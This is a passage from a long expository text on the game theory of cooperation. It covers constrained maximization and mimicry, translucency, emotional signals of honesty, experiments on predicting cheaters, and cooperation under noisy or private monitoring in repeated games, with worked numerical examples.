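In the earlier population, half the agents are constrained, m is 0.8 and e is 0.2. Constrained agents earn 2.5 and straightforward ones 1.5. A mimic that constrained agents mistake for one of their own 80% of the time would earn 1 + 5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 3. Mimicry is therefore the best of the three dispositions unless keeping up the appearance reduces the mimic's payoff by more than 0.5 per meeting. If every straightforward maximizer becomes a mimic, e rises to 0.8, and constrained agents earn 2.2 while the mimics still earn 3.

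No value of s can fix this, because the threshold requires m to be greater than e and successful mimicry makes them equal. Gauthier's defenders have to argue that good mimicry is difficult or takes a lot of resources. Robert Frank argued that emotions reveal a person's disposition because they are hard to fake. Constrained agents also have a strong reason to get better at detecting mimics, as mimics do to get better at avoiding detection. Which side is ahead is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between humans and other kinds of agent.

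### If the disposition pays, is the act rational?

Suppose a constrained maximizer has benefited from its disposition and now faces a partner who is about to cooperate. Defecting would still give it a payoff of 6 instead of 5. Many critics accept that it was rational to acquire the disposition but deny that it is rational to act on it now.

Derek Parfit made the general point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with the example of a robber who threatens a man's family to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that temporarily makes him so irrational that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but that doesn't make what he does under its influence rational. Critics argue that, in the same way, an agent may be wise to have a disposition to keep agreements but foolish to follow it on a particular occasion.

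Gauthier replies that we should assess the rationality of dispositions to choose, and that a choice is rational if it expresses a rational disposition. An agent that keeps the option of defecting at the last moment isn't constrained, so it can't have the benefits of being constrained. A partner that reads dispositions well will probably see this and defect.

This reply explains why the agent cannot plan to have both, but not why an agent that finds itself able to defect at the last moment, against a partner who has already misjudged it, should pass up the extra 1. Gauthier would say that a rational agent doesn't find itself in that position, because its disposition settles the matter. His critics would say that such an agent is lucky to have that disposition, but that this doesn't make its choice rational. The calculation of the threshold doesn't favour either side, because constrained agents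 earn the same whether their cooperative acts are rational or only the product of a profitable habit.

Spiekermann (2008), in *Norms and Games*, avoids the dispute. He assumes that some people feel committed to a rule of cooperation and asks whether they can follow it without losing too much. He borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people act on other motives most of the time, and that self-interest takes over only when they start to lose too much by doing so. A cooperative rule can then survive even if it doesn't maximise anyone's payoff, as long as those who follow it don't systematically do worse than those who don't.

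### Pooling weak impressions

So far each agent has had to judge its partner alone, but Spiekermann's cooperators can combine their judgements. Each agent in his model receives a private signal about every other agent's disposition, and each signal only has to be correct more than half the time.

After receiving their signals, the agents form two groups. A randomly chosen agent founds the in-group. Its current members then vote on the other agents one at a time, in random order, and accept or reject each by simple majority. Rejected agents go to the out-group, unless one of the groups is already full.

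Each group then plays a single public goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for many players. Every member secretly puts either 0 or 1 into a fund. The fund grows by a factor k, between 1 and 2, and all members share it equally. Defectors never contribute. Cooperators contribute if they expect the share of contributors in their group to be above 1/k, because they then get back more than they put in. If eight members of a group of nine contribute and k is 1.5, each contributor gains 0.33 and the defector gains 1.33.

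The model relies on the Condorcet jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and it becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. The table shows the effect when each judgement is right 60% of the time. Its last column applies the running game's threshold to agents who decide by majority vote whether to cooperate.

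| Independent judgements | Chance that the majority is right | Share of constrained agents above which constraint pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 11 | 75% | 12% |
| 25 | 85% | 6% |
| 101 | 98% | under 1% |

Members of the in-group still have to decide whether to contribute, and Spiekermann considers two rules of thumb for this. Under private judgement, a cooperator counts its own favourable signals about the other members. Under group judgement, it trusts the admission procedure and contributes only if it is in the in-group.

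Private judgement can lead a cooperator to defect even when everyone else in its group is a cooperator. If signals are right 60% of the time, it may have favourable signals about little more than 60% of the others. With k at 1.5 it needs to expect contributions from two-thirds, so it may well defect. Group judgement avoids this, and Spiekermann reports that it was very successful in his simulations even though it ignores much of the available information. His published article, *Translucency, assortation, and information pooling* (2007), likewise reports that simulations confirm its main claim that even weak translucency is enough if cooperators pool what they know and keep defectors out.

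The result depends on whether the voters judge independently, since eleven people repeating the same rumour are no better informed than one person who has heard it. The earliest decisions are also the least reliable, because the founder alone judges the second member and may itself be a defector. A defector that gets in earns more than the cooperators around it, and the basic procedure has no way to expel it, although Spiekermann mentions expulsion as a possibility. Cooperators can still do better than defectors on average, because most defectors end up in a group where hardly anybody contributes.

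Spiekermann also assumes that everyone votes according to their own signals. Within the model, defectors have some reason to do so, since they too want cooperators in their group. In real life they might prefer to keep out anybody likely to recognise them. Slander helped the Fooles in Vanderschraaf's simulations, and false reports could do similar damage here. Pooling makes up for weak judgement as long as the errors are mostly independent, but it is much less useful when defectors supply some of the evidence.

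### When a change of plan may show

Gauthier and Spiekermann ask whether an agent's partners can recognise its disposition. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass instead describe translucent players, whose decision to switch plans may be visible to others. Capraro and Halpern use this idea to work out when an agent who intends to cooperate should stick to its plan.

Let β be the probability that the partner will cooperate if the agent sticks to its plan, and α the probability that the partner notices a switch in time and defects too. In the running game, cooperating is worth 5β. If the agent switches, the partner cooperates only if it was going to and fails to notice, which has probability (1−α)β. Defecting is therefore worth 1 + 5(1−α)β. Cooperating is at least as good when

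5β ≥ 1 + 5(1−α)β, which simplifies to αβ ≥ 0.2.

An agent that is certain its partner will cooperate should cooperate too if the partner has at least a one-in-five chance of noticing an intention to defect. If the agent thinks its partner is as likely to defect as to cooperate, that chance has to be at least 0.4. If β, the probability that the partner cooperates, is below 0.2, the agent should defect however visible its intentions are, because there is too little cooperation to lose. Capraro and Halpern's general condition is that αβ, where α is the chance of being noticed, must be at least the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to the other side. The same ratio is the lowest discount factor at which grim trigger sustains cooperation under perfect monitoring. In both cases the agent gives up a sure gain of 1 to protect a benefit of 5 that it could lose by defecting, in later rounds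 under grim trigger and in the same meeting here.

These agents need no special disposition because they are ordinary maximizers at the moment of choice, so there is no gap between a profitable disposition and a rational act. However, the partner has to notice the switch while it can still change its own move. If the partner has already handed over its goods, α is zero and the argument for cooperating no longer holds. Gauthier's constrained maximizer would still keep the agreement in that case.

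The model also leaves out false alarms. If the partner wrongly suspects a steady cooperator with probability f, cooperating is worth 5(1−f)β, and the condition becomes (α−f)β ≥ 0.2. A partner who detects 60% of switches but also suspects half of all steady cooperators gives almost no reason to cooperate. Gauthier's threshold depends on the ratio between two recognition rates, while this condition depends on the difference between them. An agent that detects 2% of switches and never raises a false alarm has an infinite ratio, but it still deters nobody in the running game.

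### Do people behave as if others could see through them?

Capraro and Halpern developed their model to explain why many people cooperate in anonymous experiments that they play only once. They apply it to four games in which the group does best if everyone cooperates, but standard theory predicts that nobody will. The model reproduces the direction of all six regularities that experiments had already established in these games.

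| Game | What players do | Regularities in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Pay a cost to give the other a benefit, or don't | More cooperation when the benefit is higher or the cost lower |
| Public goods game | Contribute to a fund that grows and is shared equally | More cooperation when each contribution returns more to every player, and when there are more players |
| Bertrand competition | Set prices, with the lowest price winning all the sales | Less cooperation with more firms, and with a higher minimum price |
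| Traveler's dilemma | Claim compensation from an airline for identical damaged luggage, with a bonus for the lower claim and an equal penalty for the higher | Less cooperation when the bonus and penalty are larger |

The effect of numbers is the most interesting, because it goes in opposite directions in two of the games. In the public goods game, let each unit contributed return ρ to every player, including the contributor. Keeping one's own unit saves 1 − ρ. It also risks the contributions of the other N − 1 players, each of whom may notice and withdraw. Contributing is at least as good when

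αβρ(N−1) ≥ 1 − ρ.

If ρ is 0.5, αβ has to be at least 0.5 in a group of three but only 0.1 in a group of eleven. In a larger group, more people might notice a defection, so a defector has more to lose. In Bertrand competition, by contrast, a high price earns something only if every other firm also keeps its price high, and the firms then share the sales. Each additional firm makes that less likely and reduces each firm's share.

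Capraro and Halpern argue that most rival explanations, such as concern for others or errors in reasoning, do not predict all six regularities. This favours their model, but the evidence covers only the direction of each effect. The values of α and β describe what people believe, and the comparison with the experiments does not depend on measuring them. The model also starts from people who intend to cooperate and does not explain that intention. In every game except the prisoner's dilemma, it assumes that players either cooperate fully or defect fully, but in public goods experiments many people contribute exactly half.

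The model requires only that people believe others may detect their intentions. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring this belief with them from everyday life, where others often do notice their plans, and so feel visible even behind a computer screen. They cite experiments by Gilovich and colleagues in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies, and people thought their disgust was more obvious than it was. In other studies, people gave more to a common fund, or littered less, when they could see a picture of watching eyes. Such pictures might make people feel that others can read their intentions, but they might instead remind people of their reputation or of a social rule.

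If the explanation is right, some players in these experiments cooperate because they overestimate α. The partner in an anonymous experiment cannot notice a change of plan, so the true value of α is zero. In the model, a player who understood this and cared only about the money would have no reason to cooperate.

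## Can people tell in advance who will cheat?

Cooperation in a single meeting requires agents to recognise each other's dispositions. Robert Frank argues that emotions reveal these dispositions. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he points out that a blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but that being known as a blusher can be a great advantage where people need trust. He expanded the idea in his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988).

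### A conscience that others can see

The economist Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim. The victim promises not to go to the police, but both know that the victim will have no reason to keep the promise once he is free. Schelling suggested that the victim could give the kidnapper something to blackmail him with, such as evidence of a crime.

A conscience could also make it safe for the kidnapper to release the victim, if the kidnapper could tell that the victim would feel terrible about breaking his word. The victim's assurance is worthless, because a liar would give it too. Frank relies instead on signs of emotion that people cannot fully control, such as tone of voice, facial expression and eye movements.

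### Why neither type takes over

The Japanese-language review *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか* (鵜野, 2021) gives a numerical example of Frank's model. Every agent is either honest or a cheat, and agents pair up for a single joint project. Two honest agents get 3 each, and two cheats get 2 each. When a cheat is paired with an honest agent, the cheat gets 4 and the honest agent gets 1. Any pair can instead choose a smaller project that requires no trust and gives them 2 each.

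Each agent also gives off a signal, a number that averages 3 for honest agents and 2 for cheats. Chance can move it by up to 2 in either direction. A signal above 4 therefore means the agent is honest and one below 1 means it is a cheat, but a signal in between only changes the odds. Since everyone wants a partner with a high signal, agents end up with partners whose signals match their own. An honest agent accepts the full project if its partner is at least 50% likely to be honest, because an even chance of 3 or 1 averages 2.

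If reading signals costs nothing, average earnings at the two extremes are as follows:

| | Honest agents | Cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody is honest | 2.14 | 2.00 |
| Almost everybody is honest | 3.00 | 3.72 |

When honest agents are rare, only the 14% of them with signals above 4 can be sure of each other. They get a payoff of 3, and everyone else settles for the small project. When honest agents are very common, even agents with mediocre signals are trusted, so 86% of cheats find an honest partner to exploit. The rarer type does better in both cases, so the population stabilizes at a mixture.

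Frank then assumes that reading signals reduces an agent's payoff, by 0.25 in the worked example. If a share h of the population is honest and nobody inspects, an honest agent that takes the full project with a random partner earns 3h + (1−h) on average. An honest agent that inspects earns at most 3 − 0.25, or 2.75. Once h reaches 87.5%, random pairing yields at least as much, so nobody inspects. Cheats then earn 1 more than honest agents, and they spread.

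When the share of honest agents, h, falls below 87.5%, those with the clearest signals start paying to find each other. This leaves a worse pool of partners for the rest, who increasingly inspect as well or choose the small project. Cheats lose many of their victims as a result. According to 鵜野, cheats still do slightly better than honest agents when h is 62.5%, but slightly worse when it is 47.6%, so h settles somewhere between the two.

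Inspection must also be worthwhile for somebody. If it reduced an agent's payoff by more than 1, even two agents with perfect signals would prefer the small project, and honest agents could never begin to spread. In the running game, where two honest agents gain much more from trusting each other, if inspection reduced the payoff by 0.25, agents would stop inspecting only once 95% of agents were honest.

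### How hard is it to fake?

The model works only if mimicry is imperfect. 鵜野 gives the example of the monarch butterfly, which stores poison and has a wing pattern that predators learn to avoid. The viceroy copies the pattern without the poison. Both can survive because the copy is imperfect but telling the two apart takes a predator too much effort.

Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, doubts that emotions are very hard to fake, since many psychopaths appear trustworthy. He suggests that cheats may fail to spread because people find them out afterwards and their reputations suffer. If so, emotional signals would matter less than Frank thought, and cooperation would depend more on records of past conduct.

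*Emotions as strategic signals* raises a different objection, arguing that emotions can commit people to cooperating in assurance games, where each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, but not in prisoner's dilemmas. Part of this disagreement may be about which payoffs to count. If an agent's guilt would outweigh its gain from cheating, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma in money, but the agent's preferences are those of an assurance game. The agent still has to find out whether its partner feels the same way.

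### Predicting a choice after a conversation

In 1993, Frank, Gilovich and Regan tested whether people can predict who will cheat. They put 99 strangers into groups of three, explained the prisoner's dilemma and let them talk for 30 minutes. Each participant then played the game with each of the other two and predicted whether each would cooperate or defect. If both players cooperated, they got $2 each, and if both defected, they got $1 each. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. Participants knew about the game while they talked, so anyone planning to defect had a reason to seem cooperative.

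In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) combined this experiment with three of their own and with later ones by Brosig (2002) and Reed and colleagues (2012). The six studies contain nearly 1,400 predictions. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a guesser predicts cooperation from someone who cooperates, divided by the odds that a guesser predicts it from someone who defects. A ratio of 1 means that guessers cannot tell cooperators from defectors.

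| Study | Participants | Conversation | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | pairs, 10 minutes | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | groups of 3 or 4, 25 minutes | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | groups of 3, 30 minutes | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | groups of 2 or 3, 10 to 20 minutes | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |
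| All six studies combined | 702 | | 2.19 (1.34 to 3.57) |

People can therefore predict cheating better than chance, but the effect is small and the studies' results differ more than chance alone would explain. The one study in which people clearly failed used the largest groups, which may have given each person too little time with each of the others. Guessers did best in the third study, where players would learn each other's decisions. Excluding that study lowers the combined odds ratio to 1.99.

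Sparks and colleagues excluded anyone who said they intended to defect. The partners of these people always believed them, so counting these cases would have raised the estimates.

### Why the share of correct guesses misleads

In the first of the three new studies, 70% of predictions between people who already knew each other were correct. That sounds respectable until one learns that guesses unrelated to the actual choices would have been right 74.5% of the time. Chance accuracy can be this high when most people make the same choice and most guesses name it. (The interval around the 70% runs from 49% to 91%, so it is poor evidence either way.)

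Suppose that three-quarters of people cooperate. A guesser who predicts that everyone will cooperate is right 75% of the time but never detects a defector. A second guesser recognises 35% of defectors and wrongly suspects 20% of cooperators, which roughly matches the combined odds ratio. This guesser is right only 69% of the time, but has some ability to tell defectors from cooperators, since 37% of the people they suspect defect, compared with 25% of people in general.

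### Is this accurate enough for a single meeting?

A guesser with an odds ratio of 2.19 can be trusting (low d and f) or suspicious (high d and f). Applying the running game's threshold for constrained agents, with accidental exploitation included, gives:

| Cooperators wrongly suspected (f) | Defectors recognised (d) | Ratio (1−f)/(1−d) | Share of constrained agents above which constraint pays |
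|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 1.12 | never |
| 20% | 35% | 1.24 | never |
| 40% | 59% | 1.47 | 53% |
| 60% | 77% | 1.71 | 35% |
| 80% | 90% | 1.95 | 26% |

Sparks and colleagues found that people predict cooperation too often, which puts them towards the top of the table. Trusting guessers with this level of skill would lose by being constrained, even in the running game, where the gain from cheating is small. Frank, Gilovich and Regan used payoffs that are even less favourable to constraint. These are the payoffs in Gauthier's example multiplied by three, and they require the ratio to be at least 2. A guesser with an odds ratio of 2.19 reaches that threshold only by suspecting more than 84% of cooperators.

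The uncertainty matters because, at the upper end of the combined interval, a guesser who wrongly suspects 20% of cooperators has a ratio of 1.51, which is enough in the running game if about half the population is constrained. People still seem to do worse than the agents in the worked example of Frank's model. With a cut-off at a signal of 2.5, those agents would accept 70% of honest partners and 30% of cheats, an odds ratio of about 5.5.

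An odds ratio of 2.19 also corresponds to judging both cooperators and defectors correctly 60% of the time. Spiekermann's voting procedure might not help here, because people who have just been in the same conversation may well share the same mistaken impression.

### Does talk reveal the choice or change it?

The participants in these experiments talked before they chose, so the conversation may have influenced the choices they were trying to predict. Myagkov and Orbell, in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, cite several earlier experiments in which the opportunity to make promises greatly increased cooperation. If some conversations end in promises and others don't, and people mostly keep their promises, a participant who remembers what was said will predict better than chance without having detected anything about the other person from before the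 conversation.

People also tend to expect others to do what they intend to do themselves. If a good conversation leads a whole group to cooperate and a bad one leads a whole group to defect, members who assume the others share their plans will be right in both cases.

Removing people who promised to defect does not solve this problem, because promises to cooperate remain in the data. Unannounced games offer a partial check, since players have no reason to make promises about a choice they don't know is coming. Sparks and colleagues report that predictions seem less accurate in such games, and also when people judge from pictures or video instead of meeting. Both findings would be expected if accuracy depended largely on promises, but also if small talk and short clips contain less information, which is the explanation they lean toward.

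In some studies, people predicted cooperation or honesty from faces or brief recordings, but many of the people they judged had little reason to fake anything. In a stronger test, participants would secretly commit to their choices before a conversation they knew was coming, so that the conversation could reveal a choice but not change it.

The objection weakens Frank's theory less than it might seem to, because someone who keeps a promise they would gain by breaking already has something like a conscience. But if people mainly detect whether a conversation went well, their skill will not help them much with a stranger they have only observed.

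### Choosing partners by appearance

Myagkov and Orbell had students play thirteen prisoner's dilemmas for course credit, in full view of each other but without conversation. In the first five games, students were paired at random and did not know who their partners were. These games measured each student's willingness to cooperate before anyone could choose a partner. In later games, students chose partners freely, took turns choosing, or bid for partners in a sealed auction.

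Students preferred the defectors, though the researchers had expected their choices to be no better than random. A second set of experiments gave much the same result.

| | Never cooperated in the first five games | Cooperated at least three times |
|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 99 and 73 | 13 and 14 |
| Nobody chose them | 7% and 8% | 23% and 21% |
| Picked in the first half of the list | 56% and 62% | 19% and 21% |
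| Attracted an above-average bid | 54% and 59% | 46% and 21% |

(The two figures in each cell are for the first and second sets of experiments.)

If being selected early counts as being taken for a cooperator, the recognition ratio is about 0.34 in both sets, far too low for constraint to be advantageous. Pooling judgments would make recognition worse, because a majority vote strengthens an error that most voters share.

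Myagkov and Orbell conclude that defectors are better than cooperators at appearing cooperative, and that they are better at it than others are at seeing through them. The evidence for deliberate manipulation is weak, since students could not speak and the study identified no cue that passed between them. Students may have judged by looks, which are a poor guide to cooperation. There were also so few steady cooperators that a handful of unpopular ones could account for much of the gap between them and the defectors.

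In the same data, a record of past choices would have been a much better guide to who would cooperate. In the first set of experiments, students who had cooperated at least three times in the opening games cooperated in 22 of their 26 recorded later choices, while those who had never cooperated in the opening games did so in only 16 of 185.

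## How much cooperation survives when actions are seen through noise?

Two agents who deal with each other repeatedly can judge each other by past actions instead of appearance, but they may misread those actions. The deterrence condition for the repeated game assumed that nobody ever mistakes honest play for cheating. Without that assumption, the agents need a policy for responding to apparent cheating that may be honest play, and every policy that deters cheating also sometimes hurts honest agents.

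In the simpler case, the signal is public. After each round it is either good or bad, and a bad signal is more likely if an agent has defected.

### Price wars that nobody caused

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in a cartel. Several firms sell the same product and agree to restrict output to keep the price high. No firm sees how much the others produce, but they all see the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces or if demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again.

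A firm that secretly produces a little more earns more now but makes a price war more likely. The agreement holds when the expected loss from the added risk cancels out the extra profit.

In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats. Each firm can work out that the others have no reason to, so they all know that a low price came from weak demand, but they start a price war anyway. If firms were known to overlook low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and every firm would do it. No firm gains by sitting out a price war alone, because each is already producing the most profitable amount given the others' output. All the firms would gain by calling off the war together, but if they could easily agree to do that, the threat of a price war would do much less to deter overproduction.

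The punishment falls on everyone because the firms sell an identical product at a common price. Even if they suspected one member, they could not punish it alone. A cartel that divides its market by region would avoid price wars altogether, because it would quickly notice a firm selling in another's territory and so no firm would try it.

According to Green and Porter, prices can fall sharply and recover even when a cartel is working as intended. They believe the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s was an example. Economists had usually taken this pattern as a sign that a cartel had collapsed and re-formed, or that its members were fighting off a newcomer. Some concluded that regulators could leave such a market alone because competition was already emerging. In an illustration that roughly matches Porter's estimates for the rail cartel, the price has a 2.5% chance each week of falling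 below the trigger, and a price war lasts ten weeks. The firms then collude for 40 weeks on average between price wars and spend a fifth of their time in one.

### How much do honest agents lose?

The loss has a simple formula, which comes from the partnership model in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991). Wolitzky (2024) derives it for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Lectures 5–6*, and the steps are the same in the running game.

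Let b be the chance of a bad signal when both agents cooperate. If one of them defects, a bad signal is L times as likely, so its chance is Lb. After a bad signal, the agents look at a random draw that both can see. With probability x they switch to mutual defection for good, and otherwise they carry on as before. If v is the average payoff per round, then

v = (1−δ) × 5 + δ[v − bx(v−1)].

The term bx(v−1) is what honest agents expect to lose through false alarms. An agent that defects once gains 1 now and makes the punishment L times as likely, so defecting does not pay if

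1−δ ≤ δ(L−1) × bx(v−1).

The agents want x to be as small as this condition allows, which means that the two sides are equal. Then δbx(v−1) is (1−δ)/(L−1), and putting that into the first equation gives

v = 5 − 1/(L−1).

In general, if the two agents always behave alike and so are always punished together, their best equilibrium payoff is the cooperative payoff minus g/(L−1), where g is the gain from cheating.

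| Bad signals after a defection | Bad signals after honest play | L | Best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10 | 4.89 |
| 50% | 10% | 5 | 4.75 |
| 50% | 25% | 2 | 4.00 |
| 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 1.00 |

In the last row the agents could do just as well by defecting all the time, even though the signal still carries some information.

The discount factor δ does not appear in the formula, though it must be high enough for the punishment to deter at all. With L = 5, b = 10% and δ = 0.9, the agents need to punish 7.4% of bad signals, so punishment starts in about one round in 135. Each agent then loses 3.75 in every later round, or about 34 in total. With δ = 0.99, punishment can start one-eleventh as often, in about one round in 1,485, but the agents then expect 99 further rounds, so each loses about 371. The expected loss is 0.25 per round in both cases.

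Patience can make up for a signal that rarely detects defection, but not for one that is often wrong. A signal that appears after 1% of defections and 0.1% of honest rounds has the same L as the one in the table's first row, and very patient agents can earn 4.89 with either. However, δ has to be at least 0.97 with the rarer signal, compared with 0.36 with the one in the table. The ratio of the two probabilities determines how much the agents lose, and the difference between them determines how patient the agents have to be.

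### Harsh rules and forgiving ones

Real partners are more likely to follow a fixed rule for when to punish than to decide by a random draw, and some simple rules come close to the ceiling. The table compares three of them, all of which deter cheating when bad signals follow 10% of honest rounds and 50% of rounds with a defection.

| Rule that both agents follow | Payoff at δ = 0.9 | Payoff at δ = 0.99 |
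|---|---|---|
| Defect forever after the first bad signal | 3.11 | 1.37 |
| Defect forever after two bad signals in a row | 4.72 | 3.11 |
| Defect for one round after each bad signal, then cooperate again | 4.67 | 4.64 |
| Ceiling for joint punishment | 4.75 | 4.75 |

The first rule, grim trigger, does worse as the agents become more patient. A false alarm is certain to come eventually, and the longer the relationship is expected to last, the more of it will come after that alarm. Overlooking a single bad signal helps a great deal at δ = 0.9, but two in a row will also occur eventually, so in long relationships it matters more that the punishment ends.

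### Reporting less often

The ceiling rests on the assumption that agents see each signal immediately. Pearce and colleagues compare a lower interest rate, which makes future rounds count for more, with shorter periods between decisions and faster reporting of what has happened. These three changes are equivalent when monitoring is perfect, but their effects differ when there is noise, and slower reporting can then help agents cooperate.

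Suppose the agents in the example see their signals only after every second round, two at a time, and consider punishing only if both are bad. Honest agents get two bad signals 1% of the time. If one of them defects in one of the two rounds, the chance rises to 5%, so L is still 5. But honest agents now risk punishment once every two rounds instead of every round, which halves their average loss. With δ at 0.9, they can earn 4.87 instead of 4.75.

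This depends on the delay. If the agents saw a good first signal at once, they would know that no punishment could follow, and both would defect in the second round.

Agents can take this further only if they are patient enough. Waiting for three bad signals raises the best payoff to 4.92 at δ = 0.99, but fails completely at δ = 0.9. Three bad signals in a row occur only once in a thousand blocks when agents are honest, and only five times as often after a defection, so no punishment in the running game can deter cheating at that δ.

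### Making the suspect pay the partner

Joint punishment wastes payoff because both agents lose and nobody gains. Transferring one agent's loss to the other would avoid this waste when there is a false alarm, but a single shared signal does not allow it. If the first agent has to compensate the second after each bad signal, the first has good reason to cooperate, but the second has even more reason to defect, since its own defection brings on the signal that gets it compensated. Wolitzky explains that with only one signal of this kind, payoffs close to full cooperation remain out of reach even if the agents may behave differently from each other.

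Noise need not reduce the payoff from cooperation when there is a separate public signal about each agent and the agents can pay each other money. Suppose each signal is bad after 50% of defections and 10% of cooperative moves, and an agent whose signal is bad pays the other 2.5. Defecting gains 1 but raises the chance of having to pay by 40 percentage points, which costs 1 on average, so the defector gains nothing overall. With a slightly larger payment, the defector would lose money. When both agents cooperate, each pays and receives an average of 0.25 per round, so each keeps the full 5.

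The agents also need a reason to pay. If both defect forever once either refuses, refusing saves 2.5 but loses 4 in every later round, so paying is worthwhile if δ is at least about 0.39. The refusal must be visible, but this is usually easier to arrange than making the original act visible.

This is the idea behind the folk theorem for noisy public signals, and it is why Levine and colleagues required that different agents' deviations leave different traces. Their theorem does not need money, because the agents can compensate each other through future play. In the running game this is wasteful, because if the suspect cooperates for a round while its partner defects, the suspect loses 5 and the partner gains only 1. Patient agents can avoid most of this waste by aiming for slightly less than 5 each and keeping something like a running account. False alarms against one agent mostly offset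 those against the other, so the agents need lopsided rounds only when the account is far out of balance. The loss vanishes as δ approaches 1, whereas under joint punishment it stays the same.

Errors that occur together can also help agents detect cheating. Suppose that noise always reverses both agents' signals or neither. If both agents cooperate, they see either two good signals or two bad ones. If exactly one defects, the signals differ, so a mismatch proves that somebody cheated. The agents can therefore punish only mismatches and keep the full payoff of 5 however often noise occurs. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) designed a laboratory game to test whether people can use the information in such correlations. Participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with public signals that misreport each action with a fixed probability, and in one version the correlation between signals makes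 full cooperation possible.

These constructions seem to require agents to know how likely each signal is after each action. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, relax this requirement. They look for strategies that remain an equilibrium whichever possible relationship between actions and signals is the true one, and they give conditions under which a folk theorem still holds. Agents must then be able to tell from the signals which relationship is the true one, as well as who deviated.

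### When each agent sees its own signal

A public signal lets both agents know when a punishment is due, an advantage they lose when signals are private. For example, a firm that sets its own price sees its own sales but not its rivals'. If its sales fall, a rival may have undercut it, or fewer customers may have been buying that week. The firm also doesn't know whether its rivals have noticed anything wrong.

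In *Lecture 8*, Wolitzky (2024) uses a two-round example to show how much damage this can do. The first round is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, the agents get 3 each if both choose "good", 1 each if both choose "bad", and nothing if their choices differ. The second round stands in for the rest of a relationship, which can go well or badly. If the agents see each other's first moves, they can cooperate in the first round and choose "good" in the second, punishing any defection by choosing "bad" instead.

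Now suppose that each agent gets only a private signal of what the other did, and that the errors in the two signals are independent. In an equilibrium where both agents cooperate in the first round, an agent that sees a bad signal is still certain that its partner cooperated, so it attributes the signal to noise. The signal also reveals nothing about what the partner saw. The agent therefore expects the same behavior from its partner as it would after a good signal, and its best response is to ignore the bad one. But if both agents ignore bad signals, nothing deters either of them from defecting in the first round.

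The argument works even if only one signal in a million is wrong, because the agent compares that small chance of error with a chance of defection that is zero in equilibrium. So agents cannot cooperate in the first round of any equilibrium in which each strictly prefers its own strategy. Hitoshi Matsushima proved a more general version in 1991. If errors are independent and any signal can occur after any action, agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma will always defect, provided they never randomise and never react to information that tells them nothing about the other's past.

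There are several ways around this result. One is for the signals to be almost public, so that an agent that sees a bad signal can be nearly sure its partner saw it too. Short memories then help. Under grim trigger, one disagreement about a signal can leave one agent punishing while the other still believes all is well. If their behaviour depends only on the last few signals, the disagreement soon stops mattering. Hörner and Olszewski (2006), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, prove that, when public signals are informative enough, rules with limited memory can achieve almost everything that rules with unlimited memory can. They use this to show that a version of the folk theorem still holds when signals are private but almost public.

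Agents can also tell each other what signals they saw. These announcements are public even though the signals were private, so the pair can coordinate on them. But each agent then needs a reason to report honestly, which is a problem if it would be compensated for falsely reporting a bad signal.

Agents can also defect at random some of the time, which makes a bad signal evidence of defection and so worth reacting to. Researchers have built equilibria of this kind for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but Wolitzky describes them as delicate and hard to generalise.

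### Strategies that work whatever the partner has seen

Theorists have made more progress with strategies that don't depend on what an agent believes its partner has seen. In a belief-free equilibrium, an agent does equally well by cooperating or defecting, whatever its partner has seen.

A simple version has two states. A friendly agent cooperates, and after a bad signal it turns hostile with a small probability. A hostile agent defects, and after a good signal it turns friendly with the same probability. In the running game with δ at 0.9 and no errors, that probability is 1 in 36. Defecting against a friendly partner gains 1 now but brings a 1 in 36 chance of losing 36 later (4 in each of nine expected rounds), so the expected loss is also 1. Cooperating with a hostile partner loses 1 now but brings a 1 in 36 chance of gaining 36 later. The two actions are always equally good, so the agent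 has no reason to depart from the rule.

If 5% of signals are wrong, the probability has to rise to about 3.2%, and two agents who both start out friendly average 4.94 per round. The formula for joint punishment gives the same average when a bad signal is 19 times as likely after a defection as after cooperation. The two-state version therefore does as well with private signals as joint punishment does with a public signal of the same quality.

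More elaborate strategies do better. Wolitzky says that researchers have extended the belief-free approach to prove the folk theorem for very general kinds of private monitoring, and names a 2022 paper by Takuo Sugaya as a key contribution. So in principle, sufficiently patient agents can cooperate almost fully even when their signals are private.

Block and Levine complain that such equilibria involve "elaborately calibrated indifference" and that people are unlikely to use them. In the two-state example, an agent should turn hostile after 3.2% of bad signals, even though it gains nothing by doing so and doesn't believe that its partner cheated. If its partner reacts to only 2% of bad signals, the agent does strictly better by defecting while the partner is friendly. If the partner instead reacts a little too often to signals of both kinds, the agent prefers to cooperate whatever it has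 seen, so it has no reason to carry out its part of the punishment.

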